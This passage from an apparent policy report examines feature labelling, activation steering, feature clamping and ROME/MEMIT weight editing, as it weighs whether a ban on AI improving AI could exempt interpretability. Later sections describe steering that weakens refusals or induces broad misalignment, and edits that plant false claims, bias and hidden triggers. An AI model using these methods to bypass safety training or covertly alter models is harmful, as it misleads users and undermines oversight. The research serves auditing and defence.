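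The fourth row of the table gives the scores for labels produced without intervening on the model. These labels match the best input scores on the Gemma features and come within a point on Llama, but their output scores are 10 to 15 points below those of the joined labels. Vocabulary projection alone narrows the gap for hidden-state features. A ban on interventions would therefore make some labels worse and prevent anyone from running the output test to find out which ones.

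### Scoring a label by the change it predicts

Paulo and colleagues proposed intervention scoring, a different way to check a causal label. They had found a feature in Gemma 2 9B that made the model produce words related to reputation, but the texts that activated it had no simple pattern. A label based on those texts would do badly in detection scoring even though the feature's effect is easy to describe.

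The researchers collect 40 prompts in which the feature is active and cut each one off at the first active token. Ten of them go to the explainer, which sees the next tokens that became more likely under the intervention and writes a label, z. For each of the other 30, the subject model writes up to eight tokens normally and up to eight while the researchers strengthen the feature. A scorer model reads each text and computes how probable the label is as a description of what the text has too much of. The score is the average of

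log p(z | text with the intervention) − log p(z | normal text)

Suppose the label is "reputation", and the scorer gives it a probability of 0.01 after the normal text and 0.04 after the altered text. That pair contributes log 4, or about 1.39. If the intervention doesn't change the text in the way the label describes, the contribution is around zero.

Strengthening almost any feature enough will make the model repeat one word. That effect is easy to label, so a crude intervention can get a high score. Paulo and colleagues therefore compare features at a fixed intervention strength, measured by the average shift in the model's next-token probabilities. At equal strength, SAE features scored higher than random directions, and real labels scored higher than shuffled ones. Scores were also higher in later layers, probably because those layers are closer to the output.

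In layer 32 of Gemma 2 9B, features with low fuzzing scores tended to have slightly higher intervention scores, though this pattern largely disappeared in early layers. Each feature had an input label, written from activating texts and scored by fuzzing, and a separate label, written from the intervention's effects and scored by intervention. The pattern suggests that some features are easier to describe by what activates them and others by what they do. Because the two scores rate different labels, it doesn't show that a good input label predicts effects badly.

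The published tests also measure different things. One swaps activations between prompts, another asks a judge to match texts, and intervention scoring compares probabilities. Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025) note in *FADE* that the field has no standard way to evaluate descriptions, so a regulator could not simply require labels to pass an accepted test.

### Why causal labels need interventions

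All three ways of testing a causal label set an activation and look at what the model does next. It is hard to see how a test could avoid this. Rewording the prompt changes the feature's activation, but it changes many others too, so the tester can't tell which of them changed the output. Calculating the exact effect from the weights requires passing the changed activation through each of the layers that vocabulary projection skips, which is the same computation as intervening during a run.

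If the exemption forbade every intervention, an AI system could still guess from the weights that a feature promotes talk of war, but it could not test the guess. Such guesses are often wrong. On Gemma's hidden-state features, labels from vocabulary projection passed the output test 56.5 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent by chance. An auditor who wants to know whether a feature helps produce a harmful answer needs the part of the label that describes the feature's effect on the output, and that part would be untested.

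People, rather than AI systems, could run the interventions. In the output test of Gur-Arieh and colleagues, the judge model only reads text, and ordinary code clamps the features. But the test needs 12 steered texts per feature, not counting comparison texts. That is about 50,000 texts for the 4,160 Gemma features, and nobody will produce that many by hand. If a person only starts a script that an AI system wrote, lawmakers would have to decide whether the person or the AI system is intervening.

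A more direct reply is that these interventions are harmless because they are brief, run on a copy and leave nothing behind in the model. That description of the experiments is accurate. Huang and colleagues replaced activations within single runs, Gur-Arieh and colleagues clamped features for 25 tokens, and Paulo and colleagues intervened for eight tokens. None of the tests changed the subject model's weights. Running such a test doesn't in itself improve the model, which is a good reason not to treat every intervention as a forbidden modification.

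But the results of the output test remain after the run ends. They include the label and the clamping values at which a feature visibly changes the text without ruining it, which anyone who wants to steer the model would want to know. Gur-Arieh and colleagues give steering as one reason for writing output labels, and Huang and colleagues point out that model editing needs explanations that pass an intervention test. Better-tested causal labels are more useful to someone who wants to change the model.

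Nor is brevity a property of the method. The code that clamps a feature for 25 tokens can clamp it in every conversation a product has, and a copy of a model can go to customers as easily as the original can. (Whether the law should turn on how long a change lasts is a question for the section on drawing the line.)

The reply also applies only to trials taken one at a time. An AI system could try 10,000 brief interventions on a copy of a model, measure the benchmark score under each, and keep only the best. Each trial would be as short as a label test, and 9,999 of them would leave nothing behind, but the system would still be searching for a better model. In the tests above, the researchers instead scored the label by whether it predicted the output, regardless of the output's quality.

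## How steering and feature clamping change behavior

Tests of causal labels intervene on a model for a few tokens to find out what a feature does. Steering and clamping use the same arithmetic to produce a desired behavior for as long as someone wants it. Neither method changes the stored weights. On the main benchmark for comparing them, both do worse than prompting the model, which weakens the case for a ban that would permit prompts and forbid steering.

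### Building a direction and adding it

The two-dimensional example in the first section started with a ready-made direction, w. In practice somebody has to find one, usually by comparing texts. Suppose a developer wants a model to write more formally. The developer collects pairs of texts, one formal and one casual, runs them through the model and records the hidden states at one layer. Liu, Wang and Zou (2026), in *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, give the usual formula, which in slightly simplified notation is

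v = (1/N) × Σ [h(x⁺) − h(x⁻)]

Here N is the number of pairs, x⁺ is the formal text in a pair, x⁻ is the casual one, and h(x) is the model's hidden state for a text x. The result, v, is a steering vector.

This example uses two pairs of formal and casual texts with invented hidden states. The formal texts give (4, 2) and (2, 4), which average to (3, 3). The casual texts give (1, 3) and (1, 1), which average to (1, 2). Subtracting the casual average from the formal average gives v = (2, 1).

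Whatever the two groups have in common cancels out in the subtraction. If both texts in each pair are about the same subject, the subject has little effect on v. Any other difference between the groups remains in v. If the formal texts also happen to contain more refusals, v is partly a direction for refusing requests, and nobody can tell that from the numbers (2, 1).

The developer then picks a strength, α, and adds αv to the hidden state at every token, as in the first section. A positive α should make the text more formal and a negative one more casual. The steered model's output becomes part of its later input, so steering can still affect the text after the developer stops adding the vector.

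Each layer has its own hidden states and therefore its own v. For persona vectors, which steer character traits, the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes choosing the layer where steering has the strongest effect. An AI system limited to reading could compute v at every layer but could not choose among them this way, because that requires steering the model at each layer and comparing the results. Finding a good steering strength also requires trial runs.

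### Clamping a feature

Steering adds the same amount at every token, whatever the text. Clamping holds one SAE feature at a fixed value, so the amount added depends on how active the feature already was. Jørgensen and Hansen describe the clamping procedure, which they take from *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024).

The researcher runs the hidden state, h, through the SAE to get the feature activations, f, and the approximation ĥ, and records the error, e = h − ĥ. Then the researcher replaces the chosen entry, f_j, with the value α, decodes the edited list, f′, and adds the error back:

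h′ = W_dec f′ + b_dec + e

Since f′ differs from f in only one entry, everything else cancels and the equation reduces to

h′ = h + (α − f_j) d_j

where d_j is the feature's decoder direction. Clamping is therefore steering along d_j with a strength that varies from token to token. Let d_j = (0.6, 0.8), and clamp the feature to 5. At a token where h = (3, 1) and the feature's activation is 2, the researcher adds 3d_j and the new state is (4.8, 3.4). Where the feature is inactive, the addition is 5d_j, and where its activation is already 7, the researcher subtracts 2d_j.

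The error term matters because SAEs reconstruct hidden states imperfectly. In Templeton and colleagues' experiments, the reconstructions left up to 35 percent of the variance in the hidden states unexplained. If a researcher replaced h with ĥ without adding the error back, the model might behave differently even with no feature clamped.

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton and colleagues trained three SAEs, with about 1, 4 and 34 million features, on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then a medium-sized production model from the AI company Anthropic. One feature in the largest SAE was active on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge, including in Japanese, Russian and Greek. When they clamped this feature to ten times its highest activation, the model began to describe itself as the bridge.

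A less famous example is better evidence. Another feature was active on errors in computer code, such as misspelled variable names and division by zero, but not on misspellings in ordinary English. When the researchers clamped it to three times its maximum while the model read a correct program, the model predicted an error message. When they clamped it to a large negative value while the model read a faulty program, the model predicted the output of a correct one. With a small change to the prompt, the model rewrote the program without the fault, though the researchers note that this result was sensitive to the details of the prompt. The researchers had described the feature from texts where it was active, so clamping it on a correct program, where it was inactive, was a real test of the description.

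Anthropic let the public use the bridge version for 24 hours in May 2024, under the name Golden Gate Claude. When asked how to spend ten dollars, it recommended driving across the bridge and paying the toll, and when asked for a love story, it wrote about a car that longed to cross the bridge. Anthropic stressed that it had not added instructions to the prompt or fine-tuned the model (trained it further on a smaller set of examples), and called the change "precise" and "surgical". Those words fairly describe where Anthropic intervened, but the effect on the model's conversation was less precise.

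### What each operation needs

Prompting requires only a way to send text to the model, while steering requires the ability to record its hidden states and change them as it runs. In practice, only the company that runs the model or someone with a copy of the weights can do this. Clamping also requires an SAE for the layer being changed. Outsiders can clamp features in Google's Gemma 2 models because the weights and SAEs are public, but only Anthropic could do it in Claude 3 Sonnet. People who chatted with Golden Gate Claude didn't need the weights or an SAE because Anthropic did the clamping.

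Both operations leave the stored weights as they were, but a steering vector remains after the run, as a list of perhaps a few thousand numbers, and can serve again. Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, mention that a developer could keep a database of vectors and retrieve one to suit each request. (A developer can also build the vector into the weights, as the next section explains.)

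### How well steering works

The bridge demonstration shows that some features steer strongly, but not how often steering works or how it compares with the alternatives. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark to measure both. It covers hundreds of concepts and tests each method on two tasks. In detection, the method must decide whether a text contains a concept. In steering, it must make a Gemma 2 model include a concept, such as baseball, in its response to an ordinary instruction, such as "Write a poem".

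A judge model rates each response 0, 1 or 2 on three questions: whether the concept is there (c), whether the response follows the instruction (i) and whether the text is fluent (t). The overall rating is the harmonic mean,

3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/t)

and it is zero if any of the three is zero. A fluent poem with a clumsy mention of baseball might get c = 1, i = 2 and t = 2, for a rating of 3 / (1 + 0.5 + 0.5) = 1.5. A response that talked about nothing but baseball and ignored the instruction would get zero.

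The simplest competitor was a prompt. A language model wrote an instruction to include the concept, and the researchers put it in front of the task. It won easily:

| Method | Average rating, out of 2 |
|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.894 |
| Mean-difference vector | 0.239 |
| SAE feature | 0.165 |

If every failure scored 0 and every success 1.5, the prompt would have succeeded on about 60 percent of responses, the mean-difference vector on 16 percent and the SAE feature on 11 percent.

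More strength didn't solve the problem. As Wu and colleagues turned it up, the concept appeared more often, but the responses followed the instructions less well. Detection gave a very different ranking, with mean-difference vectors among the best methods and SAEs again doing poorly. (Why a direction can detect a concept well and steer badly is the subject of a later section.)

Researchers who work with SAEs replied that the benchmark had used the wrong features. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, kept only features that had a clear effect on the model's output and nearly tripled the SAE score. At one of the two layers tested, SAEs then did better than every other method that acts on hidden states, and at the other they reached 90.7 percent of the best such method's score. Part of the gain appeared before any filtering, which Arad and colleagues suggest came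 from a different sample of instructions or from instability in the judge. Tripling the SAE score of 0.165 gives about 0.5, which is still well below the score for prompting.

In May 2026, Jørgensen and Hansen argued that the labels were also at fault. AxBench had relied on Neuronpedia's automatic labels, so a feature could lose points for failing to produce a concept it had never represented. They made new labels from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users tag posts with words like "baseball". They measured how well each feature's activity predicted each tag and kept the 50 best matches. They also said AxBench had used one steering strength for all features. They tried 20 strengths for each feature, with 20 responses at each, and used some of the responses to choose a strength and others to score it.

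With better labels and individual steering strengths, SAE features came close to AxBench's score for LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains small additional weight matrices, and matched it for several forums. A random sample of 100 features with their Neuronpedia labels still scored about as badly as in AxBench, so the improvement did not come from more lenient scoring. Prompts still scored higher than features, and they also improved with the new labels, perhaps because forum tags are easier concepts to write about. But the gap between features and prompts mostly closed on the concept rating alone.

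The reply shows that SAEs contain features that steer well and have accurate labels. AxBench tested whether a method can steer toward a concept that someone else has picked, which is harder. A developer who needs a particular concept gets no help from 50 good features for other concepts. Jørgensen and Hansen themselves describe feature steering as "controlled damage" to the model and consider it more useful for research than for products.

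Much of the difficulty with steering seems to be finding the right direction. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) compared LoRA, a fine-tuning method, with a shift adapter, which is trained to learn what to add to the model's hidden states. On 500 AxBench concepts with Gemma 2 2B, the shift adapter scored 0.867, within 0.05 of LoRA's 0.914 on the same test. The study used shorter responses than the original benchmark, so neither score is comparable with the 0.894 for prompts. Shift adapters make the exemption harder to draft, because they look like steering when they run but have to be trained first.

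Liu and colleagues reached a similar view of SAE features, which they tested in groups instead of one at a time. Researchers usually rank features by how differently they behave on two sets of texts, then steer with the highest-ranked ones. Liu and colleagues took the top 50 features for a task and added 50 more at random from ranks 50 to 150. Over 32 attempts, some of these mixtures steered better than the top 100. They attribute this to SAEs often splitting one concept among several similar features, some of which rank low. Adding those similar features usually helped a little.

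One study tested steering on Llama 2 7B and Gemma 2 2B, using three tasks. When the task was to change a text's sentiment, Llama's success rate was 38 percent without steering and 45 percent with a mean-difference vector. Steering with SAE features, chosen in four different ways, gave rates between 45 and 66 percent, with some loss of fluency. In five of the six combinations of model and task, every SAE method beat the mean-difference vector, which reverses the order found in AxBench. Rankings of steering methods evidently depend a lot on the task and on how carefully researchers choose the features.

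### When a permitted prompt does more than a steering vector

In AxBench, prompts written by a model changed the output far more successfully than steering vectors did. Few people would want a ban on AI improving AI to stop one model from writing a prompt for another. If lawmakers excluded steering from the exemption because of how much it changes behavior, they would be banning a weaker method than the prompting they still allow.

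AxBench's tasks favor prompts, however. Jørgensen and Hansen point out that these models are trained to follow instructions, and no AxBench task asks for something they are trained to refuse. Prompts are much less reliable for requests that a model is trained to refuse. Steering doesn't depend on the model's compliance in the same way. *Scaling Monosemanticity* reports that clamping could change a model's stated goals and biases and could get around its safeguards. An average over requests to mention baseball is weak evidence about such cases, which would worry a legislator most.

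Prompts are also easier to inspect than steering vectors. Anyone can read "always mention baseball" and see what it is for. A steering vector is a long list of numbers, so an inspector has to rely on a label that may be wrong or run the model to find out what the vector does. The subtraction that produced the vector may also have left in something nobody intended.

A ban that covers only changes to activations and weights would still leave out prompts. An AI system could run the search from the previous section over 10,000 prompts instead of 10,000 interventions, and improve the product without editing the hidden states directly. A law against AI improving AI would have to cover that search, or its drafters would have to explain why a search over steering vectors is worse.

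On this evidence, steering is more useful for testing what a feature does than for getting ordinary behavior out of a model. A prompt is a better way to make a model mention baseball, but it can't show whether a particular feature causes the model to do so. A narrow exemption that excluded steering would therefore be a much greater loss to people testing features than to people who only want to change what a model says.

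### Protective uses

Developers have found uses for steering beyond testing. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) describes an automated method for finding directions that represent character traits. Given a trait's name and a short description, the system writes prompts that bring out the trait and prompts that bring out its opposite, then takes the difference in activations between the two kinds of response. The experiments used two open models, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, and focused on three traits: evil, sycophancy (insincere flattery) and hallucination (making up facts). Adding a trait's vector made the model show more of that trait.

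Only some uses of the vectors involve changing the model. A developer could also use them to watch for drift in a model's character, because a high reading along the "evil" vector before a response tended to predict an evil response. By measuring how strongly training examples activated a vector, the researchers could predict which data would give a model a bad trait. Some of the examples they caught had looked harmless to people and had passed a language model's inspection. In one case, answers to vague questions encouraged hallucination.

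The researchers also trained models on data that gave them bad traits, and tested ways to counteract this. Subtracting the vector after training reduced the trait but lowered the models' scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. They did better by adding the vector for the bad trait during training and removing it afterwards, which Anthropic compares to a vaccine. Because the vector already supplied the trait, training changed the weights less to produce it. The models kept their good behavior with little or no loss on MMLU.

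The last technique, steering during training, is an exception to the rule that steering is temporary and editing is permanent. The vector is gone by the time anyone uses the model, but the weights are different from what they would have been without it. Anyone drafting an exemption that allows steering because it leaves the weights alone would have to decide whether it also covers steering during training. The system also gets from the word "sycophancy" to a working vector without a human deciding how. An AI system could use the same vector to describe a model, monitor it, change its behavior or shape its training.

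Steering can help with safety audits before a model's release by letting an auditor test whether a worrying feature affects the model's behavior. Templeton and colleagues found features related to deception, power-seeking and sycophancy, but warned against inferring much from their existence. Understanding a novel requires some representation of lying. If an auditor suppresses the feature and the model's answers to sensitive questions stay the same, the feature probably isn't driving those answers. If the answers change, the auditor has reason to investigate the feature further. Jørgensen and Hansen name safety auditing as one purpose of their work, and Marin-Llobet and Ferrando's agent provided a small example when it intervened on a feature for hazardous content.

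Clamping a feature to ten times its maximum activation puts the model in a state that normal text may never produce, so the response shows an auditor what the model can do in that state rather than what users will see. Suppressing a feature can also make answers worse simply by damaging the model. A sensible control is to suppress a few unrelated features by the same amount and check whether the answers get worse in the same way.

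### What steering can do to safety training

Earlier research had found that fine-tuning a model on unsafe examples from one narrow task can make it behave badly on unrelated subjects, which is called emergent misalignment. Cao and colleagues studied whether a steering vector could also cause this more serious side effect, without changing the model's weights.

One study's main experiment steered Qwen3.5 27B, which almost never gave harmful responses without steering. A vector derived from one narrow task produced coherent harmful responses in all 16 categories of request tested, and vectors from three other narrow subjects also raised the rate of harmful responses. The effect appeared in several model families, but its severity varied widely with model size, layer and steering strength. At high strengths, the effect weakened because the text became incoherent.

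Cao and colleagues conclude that steering generally causes more severe misalignment than fine-tuning does. The overall rates support this, but they report that steering was clearly worse in only about half of the 16 categories. Previous studies had disagreed about whether a narrow steering vector has broad effects, which Cao and colleagues attribute to differences in how researchers built and tested the vectors. The finding is best taken as proof that broad misalignment can happen, not as an estimate of how often it would happen in normal use.

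Two audits from 2026 found that steering for harmless purposes can also weaken a model's safety training, so the risk remains even if developers never deploy a vector derived from unsafe examples. Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, accept that finding and argue that developers can avoid most of the damage.

Steering vectors can weaken refusals as a side effect of how people build them. Suppose that in v = (2, 1), the first number makes the text more formal and the second weakens refusals. Changing the vector to (2, 0) would keep the formality and leave refusals alone. In a real model, the two effects don't line up so neatly with the numbers, so Li and Kasneci search for a single direction whose removal from the vector brings refusals back without changing the steered behavior much or making the model refuse harmless requests.

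They tested vectors for power-seeking, self-awareness and corrigibility (willingness to accept correction). The table gives the average percentage of harmful requests that got an unsafe response when the requester tried to get around the model's safeguards, with the worst case in brackets.

| | Qwen 2.5 7B | Qwen 2.5 14B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 24.5 (43.5) | 9.0 (20.6) | 1.5 (4.7) |
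| Original vector | 35.0 (63.5) | 26.8 (59.5) | 12.5 (51.2) |
| Known refusal direction removed | 33.6 (61.4) | 18.8 (35.9) | 10.8 (51.4) |
| Learned direction removed | 15.7 (29.5) | 7.5 (20.3) | 2.3 (8.3) |

The original vectors did a lot of harm, especially to Llama, whose worst case rose from under 5 percent to over 50 percent. Earlier work had identified a direction that controls refusal, but removing it from the vectors helped only a little. Li and Kasneci's learned direction removed nearly all of the added risk. It also worked against kinds of attack they had not used in the search.

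For Qwen 2.5 7B, the repaired vectors left the model safer than it was without steering, at 15.7 percent against 24.5. This complicates the claim that the method only separates out a harmful part. The search rewards any increase in refusals of harmful requests, so some of the improvement may come from the repaired vector adding new caution. Llama's worst case also stayed above its original level. The experiments covered three behaviors, chosen because they are the easiest to steer, and models of at most 14 billion weights. The method also does not address the broad misalignment that Cao and colleagues found.

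Even with a repair available, a safety test of the unsteered model doesn't cover the steered one. A developer could test Llama 3.1 8B, find an average rate of 1.5 percent, then switch on one of these vectors and give users a model with a rate of 12.5 percent, without changing any weights. The repair also involves searching for a better vector based on how the steered model responds. An AI system that did this would be optimizing another model's behavior to make it safer, which an exemption for writing labels would not cover.

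## How model editing changes the weights

Unlike steering, model editing changes the stored weights. Most research on editing is about changing single facts. For example, an editor might want a model to say that the Space Needle is in Paris but answer every other question as before.

### A layer as a store of keys and values

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced Rank-One Model Editing (ROME). The models edited in the paper are long out of date, but researchers still use ROME as a baseline.

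ROME changes one matrix of weights, W, in a layer's MLP (the layer's block of neurons). The MLP first computes the activations of its neurons, a list of numbers k. It then multiplies k by W and adds the result, Wk, to the hidden state. Meng, Bau and colleagues treat k as a key and Wk as the value stored under it. After the model processes "Space Needle", k identifies the subject, and Wk contributes what the layer has stored about it, such as a link with Seattle. To edit the fact, they find the key, choose a new value v, and replace W with a matrix Ŵ for which Ŵk = v.

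Finding the key only requires reading the model's activations. The researchers put short random texts in front of the subject's name, ran the combined texts through the model, and averaged the neurons' activations at the last token of the name.

Choosing the value requires intervening on the model. "Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" searched for a vector that made the model predict the new answer when substituted for the MLP's output at that token. The search also penalized changes in how the model completed "Space Needle is a", so that the model would still treat the Space Needle as the same kind of thing after the edit.

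Up to this point the weights are the same as before. The last step is a calculation:

Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ, where Λ = (v − Wk) / ((C⁻¹k) · k)

The difference v − Wk is the change from the old value to the new one. The researchers estimated C, a summary of the keys that the layer usually receives, from Wikipedia text. C⁻¹k determines how much the edit changes the layer's output for any other key. After the edit, a key x produces Wx + Λ × (C⁻¹k · x) instead of Wx.

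A single edit thus involves reading, then temporary intervention, then a change to the weights. If a law prohibited AI systems only from changing the weights, an AI system could still calculate k and v and leave a person to apply the formula.

### One edit worked out

Let W be the identity matrix, which returns every key unchanged, and suppose the layer's usual keys are (1, 0) and (0, 1), so that C is the identity matrix too. The edit should give the key k = (1, 0) the value v = (1, 2). Its old value is (1, 0), so Λ = (0, 2). Writing each matrix as a list of its rows,

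Ŵ = [(1, 0), (0, 1)] + [(0, 0), (2, 0)] = [(1, 0), (2, 1)]

Both rows of the added matrix are multiples of k, which is what "rank-one" means here. The new matrix maps (1, 0) to (1, 2), as intended, and leaves the output for (0, 1) unchanged. But it maps (1, 1) to (1, 3), where W gave (1, 1). This unintended change happens because (1, 1) overlaps with the edited key. If (1, 0) represents the Space Needle, (1, 1) could represent another Seattle landmark, and the edit would have shifted the model's location for it somewhat toward Paris.

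C limits this kind of spread. Suppose the usual keys are (1, 0) and (1, 1) instead. Then C = [(2, 1), (1, 1)], C⁻¹k = (1, −1), and the formula gives Ŵ = [(1, 0), (2, −1)]. The edited key still produces (1, 2), and (1, 1) keeps its old value. The side effect has moved to (0, 1), a key the layer seldom receives, which now produces (0, −1). A real layer has thousands of dimensions where side effects can go, but it also has far more than two keys to protect.

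Meng, Bau and colleagues tested ROME on false facts, because a model is unlikely to have learned those in training. The table gives results for GPT-2 XL, in percent. The first two columns show how often the model gave the new, false answer a higher probability than the true one. The last column shows how often it still gave the true answer the higher probability for similar, unedited subjects.

| | Original wording | Other wordings | Similar subjects still right |
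|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| Fine-tuning | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| Fine-tuning with limited weight changes | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |

ROME was the only method to do well in all three columns, but its edits work in only one direction. A model edited to place the Space Needle in Paris may still name it as a landmark of Seattle. Edited models also made up related facts. After an edit changed the physicist Pierre Curie's field to medicine, GPT-2 XL generated the claim that he was known for inventing the first vaccine.

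### From one fact to thousands

ROME edits one fact at a time. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, extended it to many facts at once with a method called MEMIT. For one layer, the change to the weights is

Δ = R K₁ᵀ (C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

K₁ contains all the new keys side by side, R contains the differences between the new values and the current ones, and C₀ plays the same role as C. ROME requires the new value to be exact, whereas MEMIT balances fitting the new facts against preserving the old ones. In the example above, with C₀ as the identity matrix, MEMIT would map (1, 0) to (1, 1), halfway between the old value and the new one. It also spreads the edit over several layers (six in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights), recomputing the keys after editing each layer.

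After 10,000 simultaneous edits, GPT-J assigned a higher probability to the new false answer than to the true one in 98.9 percent of cases, and in 88.6 percent when the prompts were reworded. For similar subjects, the true answer had the higher probability in 73.7 percent of cases, down from 83.5 percent before the edits. Making the same 10,000 edits one by one with ROME brought all three figures to about 50 percent, the rate expected from choosing between the two answers at random.

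Adding 10,000 true facts to GPT-J raised its accuracy on questions about them from 26.4 to 96.7 percent. In a product, that change would be considered an improvement.

Corrections to a product, however, would arrive over months rather than in one batch. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting*, a 2024 study, applied up to 2,000 MEMIT edits to GPT-J one after another. The model lost only about a third as many earlier edits with MEMIT as with ROME, but its answers about subjects similar to the edited ones got steadily worse.

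### How well editing works now

The near-perfect scores came partly from lenient tests. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, took questions that a model had answered wrongly, edited in the right answers one at a time, and asked again. One question was whom Grete Stern had married, and the answer was Horacio Coppola. The usual test supplies "Horacio" and checks whether the model continues with "Coppola". It also cuts off the output at the length of the correct answer, so a model that went on to name a second husband would lose nothing. Yang and colleagues let the model write freely, with another model as judge. These are the results for Llama 3 8B, in percent:

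| Method | Usual test | Free answers |
|---|---|---|
| ROME, in a corrected version | 98.7 | 69.1 |
| MEMIT | 96.7 | 64.9 |
| FT-M, a form of fine-tuning | 100.0 | 56.0 |
| WISE | 91.0 | 12.1 |
| GRACE | 99.9 | 1.8 |

In the study, six methods had an average success rate of 38.5 percent on Llama 2 7B. The average is 52 percent without WISE and GRACE, which store new facts in added memory modules. Models edited with these two methods often gave the right answer and then went on to make false statements. Every method did badly when edits accumulated, and the average success rate after 1,000 edits in sequence was about 10 percent.

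An edit that passes its tests may still be shallow. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025) tested edited models on negated questions. A model edited to answer "English" to a question should not give the same answer when the question is negated, but edited models usually did. The study concludes that edits mostly create a shortcut to the target word. Some of these mistakes may come from a general weakness with negation, but a model that had learned the new fact should have done better.

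The most recent evaluation, *EditRisk-Bench* (Mao, Lin and colleagues, May 2026), supports the same conclusion. It edited false claims into three models with 7 or 8 billion weights. With ROME and MEMIT, the models gave the false answer in 72 to 99 percent of cases, but only 37 to 50 percent of unrelated answers stayed the same. When a question needed the new claim as one step in a longer chain, the answers hardly followed it, and accuracy rose by only 1 to 5 percentage points.

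### Steering stored as a bias

ROME's change depends on the key. A steering vector that somebody adds at every token doesn't, and this makes it even easier to store. Many layers compute Wx + b, where b is the bias, the stored offset mentioned in the first section. Steering the output with a vector s gives

(Wx + b) + s = Wx + (b + s)

The left side is a temporary intervention, and the right side is a model with an edited bias. The two behave identically on every prompt because the later layers receive the same numbers. If a model has no bias at that point, someone can add one.

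The table compares the rank-one edit from the worked example with a stored steering vector s = (0, 2), where b was zero before.

| Input | Original output | After the rank-one edit | With s stored in the bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 2) | (1, 2) |
| (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 3) |
| (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (1, 3) | (1, 3) |

The steering vector shifts every input equally, while the edit leaves (0, 1) unchanged. *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* (2026), a study of image generators, states the general rule that a constant vector shifts every token equally, while a change to a weight matrix produces a shift that varies with the input. Clamping can't be written as a bias either, because its strength varies from token to token.

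A constant shift can still improve a model's performance substantially. In *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation*, Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2025) trained one vector for each layer of four models, rewarding correct answers to mathematics problems, without changing the original weights. This raised Llama 3.1 8B Instruct's score on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, from 66.0 to 87.2 percent. Training all the model's weights produced the same score. Across 16 comparisons, the vectors scored between 7 points lower and 8 points higher than full training.

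Some of the other gains look larger than they are. Qwen 2.5 1.5B's score rose from 0.6 to 73.8 percent on the same problems, but an answer counted only if the model put it in a box, and the untrained model probably failed mostly because it didn't do this. Sinii and colleagues take the results as evidence that training strengthens abilities a model already has.

They call their vectors both "steering vectors" and "layer-wise biases", and compare the method to BitFit, an established form of fine-tuning that trains only the biases. A law that permitted steering but forbade changes to weights would allow these vectors to be stored in a separate file but not in the model's weights.

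### Where a fact is and where to edit it

Meng, Bau and colleagues chose the layer for ROME with causal tracing, which finds where in the computation a fact appears. The researcher runs the model on "The Space Needle is in the city of" and records the hidden states. In a second run, the researcher adds random noise to the subject's name, and the probability of "Seattle" drops sharply. The researcher then repeats the noisy run but restores some of the recorded states. If the probability recovers, those states carry the fact.

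In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether editing a fact works best at the layer where tracing finds it, using 652 facts that GPT-J knew. For each fact and layer, they computed the tracing effect, which is the share of the probability lost to noise that returns when the layer's states are restored. In one example, the probability of "Seattle" was 0.923 normally and 0.001 with noise, a loss of 0.922. If restoring a layer's states had brought it back to 0.5, the tracing effect would have been 0.499/0.922, or about 0.54. They then used ROME to insert a false answer at each of several layers and measured how far its probability rose, as a share of the greatest possible rise.

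The correlation between the tracing effect and edit success was −0.13 at layer 6, ROME's usual choice for GPT-J, and about zero at most other layers. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7 percent of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8 percent. The edits worked even though many facts appeared to be stored at layers that ROME and MEMIT don't edit.

ROME scored above 96 percent at every tested layer except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain and makes the ROME result weaker evidence on its own. But Hase and colleagues also tested MEMIT and two kinds of fine-tuning, and tasks such as erasing or strengthening a fact. Across all these conditions, the layer explained 58.5 percent of the variation on average, leaving 41.5 percent. Tracing explained at most 3.2 percentage points of the remainder, on an artificial task that used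 the same noisy input as tracing.

Hase and colleagues suggest that the model builds up a fact over many layers, and that a strong enough edit at one layer can override what the others contribute. If so, locating a fact in the model would not determine where to edit it.

The result counts against the claim that a good description of a model guides editing, at least for choosing a layer. General knowledge of how the model works still helped in designing ROME, which came from the key-and-value picture. Tracing also drew attention to the last token of the subject's name, where edits work better than at other tokens. But mapping each particular fact added almost nothing when using ROME. The experiments covered short factual statements in two models of at most 6 billion weights, and Hase and colleagues expect that interpretability will sometimes help editing.

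Researchers often edit a component to confirm that they have found the right one, and Meng, Bau and colleagues presented ROME as a tool for understanding how models store facts. But if an edit succeeds almost anywhere, its success is poor evidence of where the fact was stored. Excluding weight edits from an exemption would therefore hinder interpretability research much less than excluding the brief activation swaps that test causal labels.

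### Repairs, sabotage and fine-tuning

Editing, like steering, is dual-use. The ROME and MEMIT papers both acknowledge that it could correct a model's errors or plant false information. *Position: Editing Large Language Models Poses Serious Safety Risks* (Youssef, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) makes the fullest case for concern, arguing that editing methods are free to download, need little computing power, work well and are hard to notice. Researchers have already used them to insert false claims, social bias and hidden triggers, and to weaken safety training, sometimes on subjects far from the edit (steering can have the same side effect). Model-sharing websites don't check that uploads match their descriptions. Someone who gets a false answer from an edited model will probably take it for an ordinary AI mistake.

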